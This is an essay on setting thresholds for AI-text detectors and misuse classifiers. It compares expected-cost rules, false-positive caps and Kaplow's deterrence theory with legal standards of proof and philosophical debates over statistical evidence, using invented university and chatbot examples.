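Using the index means counting a false accusation as one-ninth as bad as a missed cheat when the base rate is 10%, and one ninety-ninth as bad when it is 1%. Hardly anyone would choose those weights when deciding on a penalty, and the weights shouldn't change just because cheating becomes rarer. Smits makes a similar point about cancer tests, where it's hard to imagine a doctor caring less about missed tumours in one sex because the disease is more common in that sex.

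At the invented university, maximizing Youden's index gives a threshold of 50, which flags 63 innocent students. If each of them received a zero, the total harm would be 636 units. A threshold of 90 would cause 80 units of harm, and giving no zeros would cause 100. The index makes more sense when a flag leads only to an easy second check, as Smits says of medical screening.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, always counts the two errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers evaluating such classifiers reported accuracy.

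### Policy caps

A policy cap sets a maximum false positive rate, so it doesn't require a cost ratio. Jabarian and Imas argue that a cap also makes detectors easier to compare, because a false positive rate of 1% means the same thing for every detector, unlike a score of 0.7.

The 1,992 human passages all date from before 2020 and consist of 1,000 extracts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a matching set. The ranges in this table are across genres and AI models.

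| | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Youden's index** | | | | |
| Human passages flagged | 0–0.8% | 0–2.2% | 0–2.4% | 31–78% |
| AI passages missed | 0–2% | 0–4.5% | 0–7% | 0.5–51% |
| **0.5% cap** | | | | |
| Human passages flagged | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0% | 0.50% |
| AI passages missed | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | Over 99% |
| **1% cap** | | | | |
| Human passages flagged | 1.00% | 1.04% | 0.71% | 1.00% |
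| AI passages missed | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | Over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught most AI text. GPTZero met it only by flagging nothing, apparently because about 14 human passages got the same top score as the AI passages, so no threshold could separate them. Relaxing the cap to 1% allowed those 14 to be flagged, and GPTZero then caught at least 97% of the passages from each model. An institution should therefore try several nearby caps before rejecting a detector.

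Pangram also did better on two harder tests. It flagged at most 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words in any genre. After the humaniser StealthGPT reworded the AI passages, Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

These results probably make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. Ten flags among 1,992 passages are also compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 0.9%. Half of the passages came from novels, which aren't much like homework.

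Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would let schools permit tools such as Grammarly, since a detector would rarely flag text that had only been polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, however, Pangram flagged about 80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts at a threshold of 0.6. A school that allows light editing therefore needs to include edited essays in the innocent sample when it sets the cap.

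### Caps on new kinds of text

A cap on the false positive rate holds only for text like the text used to set the threshold. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set thresholds aiming for a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). At those thresholds, a detector called Binoculars flagged 29% of human-written passages of 10 tokens, while a simpler detector flagged 1%.

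Binoculars' false positive rate rose on short texts because its score behaves like an average over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. If human texts have the same average score at every length, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate gives about 12% on texts a quarter as long. With the simpler detector, the average score of human texts also fell on short texts, which kept them below the threshold.

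Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate back to 5%. But short texts still contained little evidence, and at 10 tokens Binoculars caught only 11% of AI passages. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that the detector gives no verdict at lengths where it catches too few of them. Their corrected thresholds were still averages over different sources. At 50 tokens, one of them flagged 13.2% of human text from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news.

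Enforcing a cap on false positives can also reveal how little AI text a detector catches at an acceptable error rate. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector for Kazakh flagged 9.5% of human text at the standard threshold of 0.5. Resetting the threshold using human text that the detector hadn't seen cut this to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 33% of the text from one Kazakh language model, down from 78%.

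*IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in long documents, caps its false positive rate at 1% on 80,000 human documents. It then measures the rate again on every new collection, because the cap may not hold there.

### Stating the costs or setting a cap

The expected-cost rule requires someone to say openly that, for instance, a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat, so students can dispute the figure. A cap on the false positive rate also implies a cost ratio, although it sounds more technical. At the invented university, a 1% cap gives a threshold of 80. With a 10% base rate, that threshold is the best choice only if a false accusation is between 1.5 and 4.2 times as bad as a miss. If the base rate falls to 1%, the same threshold is best only if a false accusation is less than half as bad as a miss, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 89% to 42%.

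A cap on the false positive rate limits the risk to each innocent person on average, but it doesn't make a flag trustworthy. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* describes a target of under 1%, and a school that accepts the default lets Turnitin decide how many false accusations are tolerable.

The main advantage of a cap on the false positive rate is that it requires much less information. The institution needs a sample of innocent texts, but no base rate or estimate of harm. It can also explain the cap in one sentence and check whether it has stayed within the limit.

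Smits points out that the expected-cost rule doesn't need exact figures either. At the invented university with a 10% base rate, the best threshold for a zero is 90 at any cost ratio between 4.2 and 20, so people who disagree about whether a false accusation is five or fifteen times as bad as a miss can still agree on the policy. When a range of plausible ratios doesn't settle which detector to use, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing each detector's average harm over that range.

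Uncertainty is more troublesome when one possibility is a disaster. In the earlier biology example, a wrong refusal cost $50 and a miss cost either $10,000 or $10 on average, depending on the assumed chance of disaster. The resulting thresholds are 0.5% and 83%. A company that thinks the two assumptions are equally likely should average the harms, which gives about $5,000 per miss and a threshold of about 1%, rather than average the thresholds, which gives 42%. Nearly all of the average harm comes from the pessimistic assumption, so the company needs a good reason for taking that assumption seriously.

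Neither method, as described, accounts for how the threshold changes people's behaviour. Kaplow argues that this matters a great deal for penalties, because a lower threshold deters some harmful acts but also discourages some useful ones. The best threshold is then the point where lowering it slightly would cause as much harm by discouraging useful acts as it would prevent by deterring harmful ones. The probability that a particular person is guilty no longer determines where to set it. A university that gives zeros mainly to discourage other students would need to know how many of them respond to the threshold, which is much harder to measure than an error rate. The basic rule suits blocked requests better, because a block works mostly by stopping that particular request.

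### Whether benefits can outweigh a claim not to be punished

Ligertwood objects that Kaplan's formula could justify convicting someone on very little evidence. For example, a suspect in a series of burglaries might be unemployed, have a criminal record and have no family to support. A jury might decide that a wrong conviction would do this person little harm, while acquitting the real burglar would do a great deal. Under the formula, the jury should then convict even if guilt was improbable. A university could reason the same way about a student who was already failing.

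In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe raises the broader objection that even if mathematical methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally.

Defenders of the formula can reply that it leaves open what counts as a cost. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that it doesn't assume utilitarianism, although it does require numerical values that can be compared between people. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory can guide legal factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". If those costs include only injustices, such as undeserved punishment, a wrong conviction counts no less when the defendant is unemployed.

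This reply deals with the burglary example, but it still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the wrong done to an innocent person. Someone who thinks no benefit could outweigh that wrong has to treat C_FP as infinite, which sets the threshold at 100%. Since evidence is never certain, nobody could then be punished for anything. A more moderate view is that everyone is entitled to a limit on their risk of wrongful punishment, however much others would gain from raising that limit.

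A policy cap resembles such a limit, but it protects only the average person. Under Garland's worst-case bound, a detector that extended the guarantee to every student could catch very little. An institution could instead set a minimum probability of guilt for each penalty and keep to it even when lowering it would strengthen deterrence. Blocking a request needs no such minimum, because a request can be refused without accusing anyone.

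## What legal standards of proof are for

American courts use one of three standards of proof to decide a trial, depending on the kind of case. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, Seltzer and colleagues (2016) asked 124 judges to express each standard as a percentage, and their average answers are below. The last column gives the cost ratio that would justify each percentage under Kaplan's formula.

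| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Ordinary civil cases | 54% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights, many fraud cases | 73% | 2.8 |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | 90% | 9.1 |

In an ordinary dispute over money, a wrong verdict seems about equally bad for either side. The US Supreme Court explained in 1979 that under the preponderance standard, the parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". Hazel's *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* (2024) shows that courts tend to demand clear and convincing evidence when a wrong finding would take away someone's liberty or an important right, do permanent harm, or leave a stigma. A finding of cheating can leave a stigma. But Hazel considers a higher standard the least reliable way to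 protect defendants, partly because jurors struggle to understand the differences between standards. Courts can also make the accuser prove intent. In a cheating case, that might mean proving that the student knew the tool was forbidden.

### Whether to attach numbers at all

Judges disagree about how much certainty proof beyond reasonable doubt requires. In a survey that Rita Simon and Linda Mahan published in 1971, about a third equated it with complete certainty, a third with 90% or 95%, and a third with 80%. Jurors in the same research put the standard at 7.9 out of 10 on average, barely above the 7.3 they gave to preponderance of the evidence.

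Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, argue that this confusion sends one defendant to prison and lets another go free on the same facts. They want judges to give jurors a percentage. Jurors might well use it, since Seltzer and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which rewording the legal definitions did not affect mock jurors' verdicts, but higher percentages (51%, 71% or 91%) led to more acquittals.

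Other lawyers think putting a number on reasonable doubt is false precision. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, DC overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only evidence was one witness, who was "seven or eight" out of ten certain. The majority compared that rating with the judges' answers in Simon and Mahan's survey. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The dissent had a point, because neither a witness's seven out of ten nor a detector's raw score is a calibrated probability.

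Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, treats preponderance as a ratio between the probabilities of the two sides' accounts instead of a 50% threshold. Suppose a university must show both that AI wrote an essay and that the student meant to deceive. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, the probability of both is only 49%, so the case fails under a 50% threshold. Under a ratio test, the university could still win if the student's account was less than 49% likely.

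A numerical standard of proof seems more useful for writing a policy than for deciding a case. No disciplinary panel can tell an 88% probability of guilt from a 92% one, but a university choosing between two policies can estimate how often each would punish an innocent student.

### Ten guilty people for one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers often turn this into a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. Pi and colleagues propose calculating jurors' percentages from such ratios.

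DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this doesn't work, because Blackstone's ratio compares the numbers of each type of error, while Kaplan's formula uses how bad each error is. A 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many of the accused are guilty and how good the evidence is. In these invented examples, a court tries 1,000 people and convicts only when guilt is more than 91% probable.

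| Guilty, of 1,000 | Evidence points to | Probability of guilt if it does | Guilty who go free | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% of the guilty, 2% of the innocent | 98% | 100 | 10 |
| 900 | 80% of the guilty, 2% of the innocent | 99.7% | 180 | 2 |
| 500 | 99% of the guilty, 2% of the innocent | 98% | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 80% of the guilty, 2% of the innocent | 82% | 100 | 0 |

The first court frees ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, which happens to match Blackstone's ratio. With more guilty defendants, the ratio becomes ninety to one. With better evidence, the court convicts two innocent people for every guilty one it frees, though it makes far fewer mistakes overall. In the last row, the evidence never reaches 91%, so the court convicts nobody.

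The third court could reach a ratio of ten to one by freeing another 95 guilty people, without convicting any fewer innocent people. DeKay concludes that it is a mistake to aim for a particular ratio of errors, but does not object to probability thresholds themselves.

A threshold can instead be based on how bad the two errors are across a whole class of cases. DeKay notes that Tribe expected lawmakers, not juries, to use a formula like Kaplan's, and that the Supreme Court wants the standard settled before the trial. Setting it this way also answers Ligertwood's burglary example, because a jury could no longer lower the standard for a defendant with little to lose.

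### Laudan, Epps and their critics

The philosopher Larry Laudan thinks the law puts too much weight on avoiding false convictions. In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) reports a Google Books search that found about 6,300 discussions of false convictions and 144 of false acquittals. Legal systems also rarely check acquittals, because nobody can be tried twice for the same crime. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan (2008) proposes instead comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone falsely acquitted. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, summarises the aim as minimising harm from both sources.

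This suits a university better than an AI company, because the same honest students face both risks at a university, while the victims of fraud that an AI company misses are mostly strangers. The two risks also need to be weighted by how much harm each does, so the cost ratio is still needed.

The law professor Daniel Epps raises a broader objection in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015). He argues that a preference for acquittal may be right for a juror in one case but wrong for someone designing the system. If fewer guilty people are convicted, legislators may make sentences harsher to keep up deterrence, and the innocent people who are still convicted then serve those sentences. Crime may also rise, leading to more arrests and more chances to convict the wrong person. A conviction also carries a heavier stigma where the public believes that courts almost never convict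 the innocent.

A university that rarely catches anyone may likewise compensate by expelling students for a first offence, which is worse for the few innocent students it finds guilty.

Epps's critics accept that such effects exist but doubt that they are large. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, replies that many of the pressures would exist under any standard of proof. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur cite research on happiness suggesting that being convicted affects a person's wellbeing much more than the length of the sentence does. If so, sparing some innocent people is worth longer sentences for others. Laura Appleman objects that criminal trials set the state against an individual, which makes the errors different in kind.

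Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, concedes that the first article was one-sided and didn't show that Blackstone's principle harms the innocent on balance. The remaining claim is that nobody can defend the principle just by saying that a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. This modest claim seems right. Epps considers it premature to change any rules, and points to Alec Walen's retributive defence of a high standard of proof, which doesn't rest on counting consequences.

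The public may be less committed than lawyers are to Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In national surveys of more than 12,000 people, *Error Aversions and Due Process* found that a majority of Americans rated the two errors as equally bad.

### Kaplow's argument from deterrence and chilling

Kaplow takes the system designer's view further and asks how a threshold changes what people do before anyone accuses them. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, sets up the problem with two groups. Some people have a chance to do something harmful, and others have a chance to do something useful that could be mistaken for it. The argument then goes like this:

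1. People act if they gain more from the act than they expect to lose through punishment. The expected loss is the chance of coming under scrutiny, times the chance that the evidence then crosses the threshold, times the size of the penalty.
2. Lowering the threshold raises the expected loss for both groups. It rises more for the harmful group, because harmful acts produce incriminating evidence more often.
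3. Only people who were close to undecided change their minds. Society gains when a harmful act doesn't happen, and loses when a useful one doesn't.
4. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the loss catches up with the gain, which is the balance described earlier.

In the likelihood-ratio form that Kaplow uses, the institution should punish when:

likelihood ratio > (chilled × loss per chilled act) / (deterred × gain per deterred act)

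"Chilled" and "deterred" are the numbers of people in each group who respond to a small increase in the risk of punishment. Under preponderance, the likelihood ratio must exceed the prior odds of innocence, which are the odds before anyone sees the evidence. This threshold has no terms in common with the one in Kaplow's rule.

Suppose the invented university uses its detector with a zero as the penalty, and honest students can avoid false flags by giving up a grammar tool that the rules allow. For each extra percentage point of risk, 4 would-be cheats write their own essays and 80 honest students drop the tool. Preventing a case of cheating is worth 1 unit, and losing the tool harms a student by half a unit.

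| Change in threshold | Added risk for cheats | Added risk for tool users | Gain from deterrence | Loss from chilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 80 | 25 points | 0.7 points | 100 | 27 |
| 80 to 70 | 15 points | 1.1 points | 60 | 44 |
| 70 to 60 | 9 points | 1.7 points | 36 | 67 |

The university should stop at 70. The formula gives the same answer, because the required likelihood ratio is (80 × 0.5) / (4 × 1), or 10, and the ratio is 13.5 for scores from 70 to 79 but only 5.4 for scores from 60 to 69.

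A student who scores between 70 and 79 is 60% likely to have cheated if the base rate is 10%, and 12% likely if it is 1%. Kaplow's rule gives that student a zero in both cases, as long as the number of students deterred from cheating and the number discouraged from legitimate work stay the same.

The threshold depends heavily on these responses, which are hard to measure. If would-be cheats were desperate and responded only an eighth as strongly, the required ratio would be 80 and the threshold would rise to 90. Students also respond to the risk they imagine, which may bear little relation to their university's real threshold.

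A higher threshold can even increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose 1,000 students use the grammar tool and 2% of them, or 20 students, get a zero. If a higher threshold cuts that rate to 1%, and the lower risk encourages 2,000 more students to use the tool, 30 students get a zero. Kaplow would probably still count that as an improvement, because 2,000 more students have a useful tool.

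These results depend on chilling. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, first considers a simpler case in which people choose only between a harmful act and doing nothing, and may be punished by mistake even for doing nothing. The only effect of wrongful punishment is then to make innocence less worthwhile, and the best threshold is the one that maximizes Youden's index. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* suggests that the common-law standard, preponderance of the evidence, may be efficient because it gives people the greatest incentive to behave well. Kaplow replies that such results match preponderance only if the base rate is 50%.

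### Monitoring, investigation and auditing

The best threshold also depends on how people come under suspicion. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, compares three methods:

- **Monitoring** means watching for harmful acts, as a police patrol does. A classifier that scans all of a chatbot's traffic is similar.
- **Investigation** starts with a known harm and looks for the culprit, as when a company traces a cyberattack to one of its accounts.
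- **Auditing** means checking a random selection of acts, such as calling in one student in twenty to explain their essay.

When monitoring for misuse, checking more cases deters it while discouraging less legitimate activity than lowering the threshold would. At a threshold of 80, the invented detector flags guilty students 73 times as often as innocent ones. If the university has been checking only some essays, checking more of them adds flags with the same ratio. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds only weaker cases, for which the ratio is 13.5. However, checking more essays costs money, unlike lowering the threshold.

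Raising the penalty along with the threshold can also keep deterrence constant while reducing chilling, so Kaplow's monitoring model favours the harshest possible penalties, imposed only on very strong evidence. Epps worries about this trade, which spares most innocent people but ruins a few.

With investigation, deterring harmful acts also reduces the number of searches that might catch the wrong person. A stricter threshold may therefore lead to more wrongful punishments, because it allows more harmful acts and so more investigations. With auditing, people behave as they do under monitoring, but every act that might need an audit costs money. Discouraging a useful act therefore does less net harm than it would under monitoring, and can even be a benefit if auditing the act would cost more than the act is worth. This doesn't mean that one method always needs a lower threshold than another,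 since each suits different circumstances.

### Fairness and people who can't be deterred

In the basic version of Kaplow's theory, punishing an innocent person matters only because it discourages other innocent people from legitimate activity. The theory gives no weight to the harm that a wrongful punishment would do to the student with a 12% chance of being guilty. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* includes an extension that counts every wrongful punishment as a harm in itself, but this could either raise or lower the best threshold. A higher threshold protects innocent people who come under scrutiny, but it also discourages fewer people from legitimate activity, so more innocent people come under scrutiny.

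The extension still treats unfairness as one more harm to weigh against deterrence, so it does not replace the minimum probability of guilt suggested in the previous section. Preponderance seems the lowest defensible minimum for any penalty, because below it the university would be punishing someone who was probably innocent.

The basic theory also applies poorly to misusers who can't be deterred, such as a government-backed spy. If hardly anyone can be deterred, the theory requires very strong evidence before punishment. But a company bans a spy to stop the spying, regardless of the effect on others. Kaplow uses the expected-cost rule for such decisions. The extension includes penalties that prevent further misuse as well as deter it, and there is again no general answer about whether the threshold should rise or fall.

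### Which standard for which sanction

DeKay's argument rules out deriving a standard of proof from Blackstone's ratio, and neither Laudan nor Epps offers a percentage to replace it. The expected-cost rule, court practice and Kaplow's theory give more definite answers. The court column is an analogy, since universities and companies aren't criminal courts.

| Sanction | Expected-cost rule | By analogy with courts | Kaplow's theory |
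|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with no record | 50% | Preponderance | A low threshold, if warnings deter anyone and chill few |
| Failing grade | 75% to 91%, for cost ratios of 3 to 10 | Clear and convincing, because of the stigma | Whatever balances deterrence and chilling (60% in the example) |
| Expulsion | 99% | At least clear and convincing | Usually stronger evidence than for a failing grade |
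| Permanent ban from one AI service | 50% to 91% | Preponderance if the user can easily switch, otherwise clear and convincing | The expected-cost rule, if the aim is to stop that user |

Clear and convincing evidence is a sensible standard for a failing grade. Kaplow's lower figure depends on guesses about how students respond, and a university that guessed wrong would punish innocent people without any benefit. A ban that also closes someone's email and payment accounts should meet the same standard as expulsion.

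Requiring 99% certainty for expulsion can make sense even though judges associate 90% with sending someone to prison. A university that is only 95% sure can still give a zero, while a criminal court that acquits usually has to let the defendant go.

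## Whether a classifier score alone can prove misuse

Many philosophers and lawyers think some evidence can't justify a finding of guilt, no matter how probable it makes guilt. Their usual example is a statistic about a group.

In Cohen's gatecrasher case (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, which meets the preponderance standard. The organisers could therefore sue all 1,000 and win every case, including the 499 against people who had paid.

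Nesson's prison-yard case (1979) raises the same problem for criminal law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes it, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict on that basis.

Similarly, suppose a school's computer log shows that 100 of the 110 students in a class pasted chatbot text into their essays, but doesn't show which 100. Each student is 91% likely to have cheated. In a second class, where 10% of essays are AI-written, the essay detector from the earlier examples flags one student, who is also 91% likely to have cheated. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, both cases are right at the threshold for a zero. But giving everyone in the first class a zero seems much worse than giving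 one to the flagged student.

In the first class, the 91% comes entirely from the prior odds of guilt, which are 10 to 1. The log would look the same whichever ten students were honest, so its likelihood ratio for any particular student is 1. In the second class, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the flag raises them to 10 to 1 because it has a likelihood ratio of 90. Some legal scholars therefore want courts to look at the likelihood ratio instead of the final probability. Others reply that a group statistic's likelihood ratio can be well above 1, or that nobody can say what it is.

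### Three explanations

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a taxi that forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab operates six of the ten taxis in town, so it is 60% likely to be responsible. Thomson suggests that people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the act, which the 60% figure lacks. A witness's report that the taxi looked red has such a connection, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence of an earlier event can have one too. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain the accident.

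Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If a court finds against a spectator called John only because most spectators were gatecrashers, its belief isn't sensitive. Had John bought a ticket, the percentage of gatecrashers would have been practically the same, and the court would still have found against him. A belief based on a video of John climbing the fence is sensitive, since the video probably wouldn't exist if he had paid.

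In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith proposes that any finding of guilt require "normic support", meaning evidence that would make innocence need a special explanation. In Smith's example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, but the shop sold only one. Joe is among them, so he is 99% likely to be a thief. His innocence would need no special explanation, because one of the 100 had to be the paying customer. If a witness had sworn to seeing Joe steal the television, his innocence would need explaining, perhaps by a lie or a hallucination. A court could require a high probability of guilt as well.

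Smith also objects to the sensitivity test. A court can reasonably believe an unchallenged witness, even if that witness was secretly prepared to tell the same story about an innocent person. And suppose Joe stole a television only because looting had broken out. He would have gone home without one if he were innocent, so the evidence against him is sensitive, but it still seems too weak. The court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

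### Applying the tests to a score

A detector's score has the causal connection Thomson requires, because if a chatbot wrote the essay, its word choices produced the high score. But Thomson adds that seeing a taxi is evidence only that the car was a taxi, not that it was red, because redness plays no part in making a car look like a taxi. Similarly, a score is evidence only of the features the detector responds to. Park and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT flagged more manuscripts after human editing, so its flags were partly evidence of polish, which people can add too.

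The results of the sensitivity test differ between students. With a false positive rate of 1%, most students would have received a low score if they had written the essay themselves, but a student whose own prose resembles a chatbot's might not have. In an earlier example, 1% of honest students wrote in a style that the detector flagged half the time, and it flagged the other honest students' essays 0.5% of the time.

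The university can tell which kind of student wrote the essay from the student's supervised work, but not from the score. The next table shows how strong a new flag is as evidence after the university has run the detector on five of the student's exam essays. It assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and that the base rate is 10%.

| Flags on the five exam essays | Likelihood ratio of a new flag | Probability of guilt |
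|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 90 | 91% |
| None | About 175 | 95% |
| One | About 26 | 74% |
| Two | About 2 | 18% |

Two earlier flags are a strong defence if the student wrote the flagged essays under supervision, because they suggest that the detector mistakes the student's own writing for AI text, though an accuser might take them as a sign of habitual cheating. However, the detector may behave differently on exam essays, which are usually shorter and rougher than coursework.

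A score does worst on Smith's test, because a detector flags some honest essays even when nothing has gone wrong, so a false flag needs no special explanation. A known error rate isn't itself the problem, because an eyewitness could have one too. Smith discusses a court case about a yellow truck with the logo of Hertz, a vehicle rental company. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, but one that it didn't own would still need some explanation. A false flag caused by a plain writing style hardly needs one, but an honest essay with a stray "Here is a revised version of your essay" in its second paragraph would.

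A score on a single request can fail all three tests as evidence of a chatbot user's purpose. The score reflects only the wording, and an innocent toxicologist could use the same wording as a poisoner. A toxicologist's interest in poisons also needs no special explanation.

### The case for relying on high probabilities

Legal probabilists treat a standard of proof as a probability and think that evidence that reaches that probability can be enough. They can argue that the preference for witnesses over statistics is a bias, since research has shown that eyewitnesses are often unreliable. In *The disvalue of knowledge*, Papineau (2019) calls the concept of knowledge "a relic of a bygone age" and argues that concern with it distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence.

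Enoch and colleagues partly agree. For their own children, they would choose a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty. They instead distrust group statistics because relying on them ruins people's incentives. If 98% of spectators are gatecrashers and the court goes by that figure, a spectator named John will be punished whether or not he pays, so he has no reason to pay.

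Giving everyone in the class of 110 a zero would likewise remove students' incentive to write their own essays. Using the detector preserves most of that incentive, because writing honestly reduces a student's risk of being flagged from 90% to 1%. But if the detector flags a student's own writing half the time, honesty reduces that student's risk only to 50%.

Opponents of probabilism often quote the nineteenth-century lawyer Thomas Starkie, as Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* does in its opening. Starkie wrote that if some probability short of certainty were enough to convict, the law would be sacrificing an innocent person to punish the rest. But a court that relies on witnesses also knows that some of them will be wrong. Another objection is that a probability threshold could convict at 94% and acquit at 93%. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* replies that almost any standard has sharp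 cut-offs, and that numbers only make them explicit.

DNA is the probabilists' best example. In a "cold hit", the police find a suspect by searching a database, and the match may be almost the only evidence. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), an appeals court judge wrote that such a match can support a guilty verdict if the chance that someone else left the sample is one in a quintillion. Ross notes that some philosophers who reject bare statistics make an exception when the chance of error is this small. Enoch and colleagues think DNA passes their test anyway, because an innocent person's DNA most likely wouldn't have been at the scene.

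Smith accepts that a cold-hit DNA match fails the normic test, since the match could be a coincidence that needs no further explanation. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if this is right, virtually no evidence used at trial can pass. This is a serious problem for Smith's test, and a one-in-a-quintillion match does seem able to show who left a sample.

Even Pangram, which wrongly flagged one in 5,000 scientific abstracts, is far less accurate than the DNA match in the Missouri case. The judge there also required the DNA's location, quantity and type to be inconsistent with casual contact, so the tiny probability of a chance match wasn't enough by itself.

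A detector's score needs similar support. Schnell separates four claims: that a text resembles AI output, that an AI produced it, that a particular person used the AI, and that this broke the rules. Moving from each claim to the next requires more evidence or assumptions.

Probabilists also have reason to distrust a case based only on a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kaye's argument that a court should lower its estimate of guilt when the evidence is suspiciously thin, and Nance's view that an accuser should lose if the case lacks evidence one would reasonably expect. In the prison yard example, no more evidence exists, but a university can nearly always ask for drafts or talk to the student, so it has little excuse for relying on a score alone.

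This is a better reason not to punish students based on a score alone than any of the three philosophical tests, because people can accept it whatever they think about the prison yard example. It doesn't apply to blocking a request, because blocking accuses nobody. Enoch and colleagues point out that some uses of statistics, such as taking precautions against harm, don't seem suspicious.

### Facts about a person's group

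A classifier score depends on what a student handed in. The student's first language or country would be the same whether or not they cheated, so these facts fail all three tests as evidence of guilt. They can still affect the calculated probability of guilt, because the base rate depends on which group is used and every student belongs to many groups. Choosing the group is called the reference class problem.

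Suppose the detector flags a student who belongs to all the groups in this table. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to justify giving the student a zero when the cost ratio is 10.

| Group | Share of essays that are AI-written | Probability of guilt after a flag | Likelihood ratio needed for a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who attend every class | 2% | 65% | 490 |
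| Everyone on the course | 10% | 91% | 90 |
| Students from the same country | 30% | 97% | 23 |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". That doesn't settle which class to use here, since the class of students who attend regularly and the class of students from the same country might be equally narrow, and there may be no statistics on students who are in both.

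A court faced this problem when sentencing Charles Shonubi, whom officers had caught smuggling heroin into New York in 1991. The prosecution said he had made seven earlier trips and used the cases of 117 other Nigerian smugglers to estimate the total amount he had smuggled. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so he could have been compared with other toll collectors instead. One proposal is to define the comparison group using only features that are statistically related to the outcome, which would rule out toll collectors as the group.

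But a statistically relevant group can still be unfair to use. Dahlman suggests also asking whether a reference class puts people at an unfair disadvantage. In the table, an honest student could get a zero on evidence about 21 times weaker than the university would need against a regular attender, just because other students from the same country cheat. A university can avoid this by using one base rate for everyone who does the assignment and keeping nationality and similar facts out of any misuse case.

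Facts about a person's group can still help the accused, because the false positive rate also depends on the group. If the detector flags 5% of second-language writers' honest essays, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 18 instead of 90. At a 10% base rate, the probability of guilt falls from 91% to 67%. Similarly, asking a chatbot about dangerous viruses is less suspicious if the user is a biologist. A disciplinary panel or reviewer can use such facts to explain why someone was flagged without using them as a reason to flag anyone.

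### When two detectors agree

If a second detector also flags an essay, and each detector has a likelihood ratio of 90, multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. This means that, among honest essays, a flag from one detector doesn't make a flag from the other more likely, and the same is true among AI-written essays. Combining flags on two essays by one student requires the same independence.

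Courts have convicted people after wrongly treating pieces of evidence as independent. In 1964, Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for robbery because they matched a description of the robbers. At trial, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have all six. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards may be more likely to have moustaches too.

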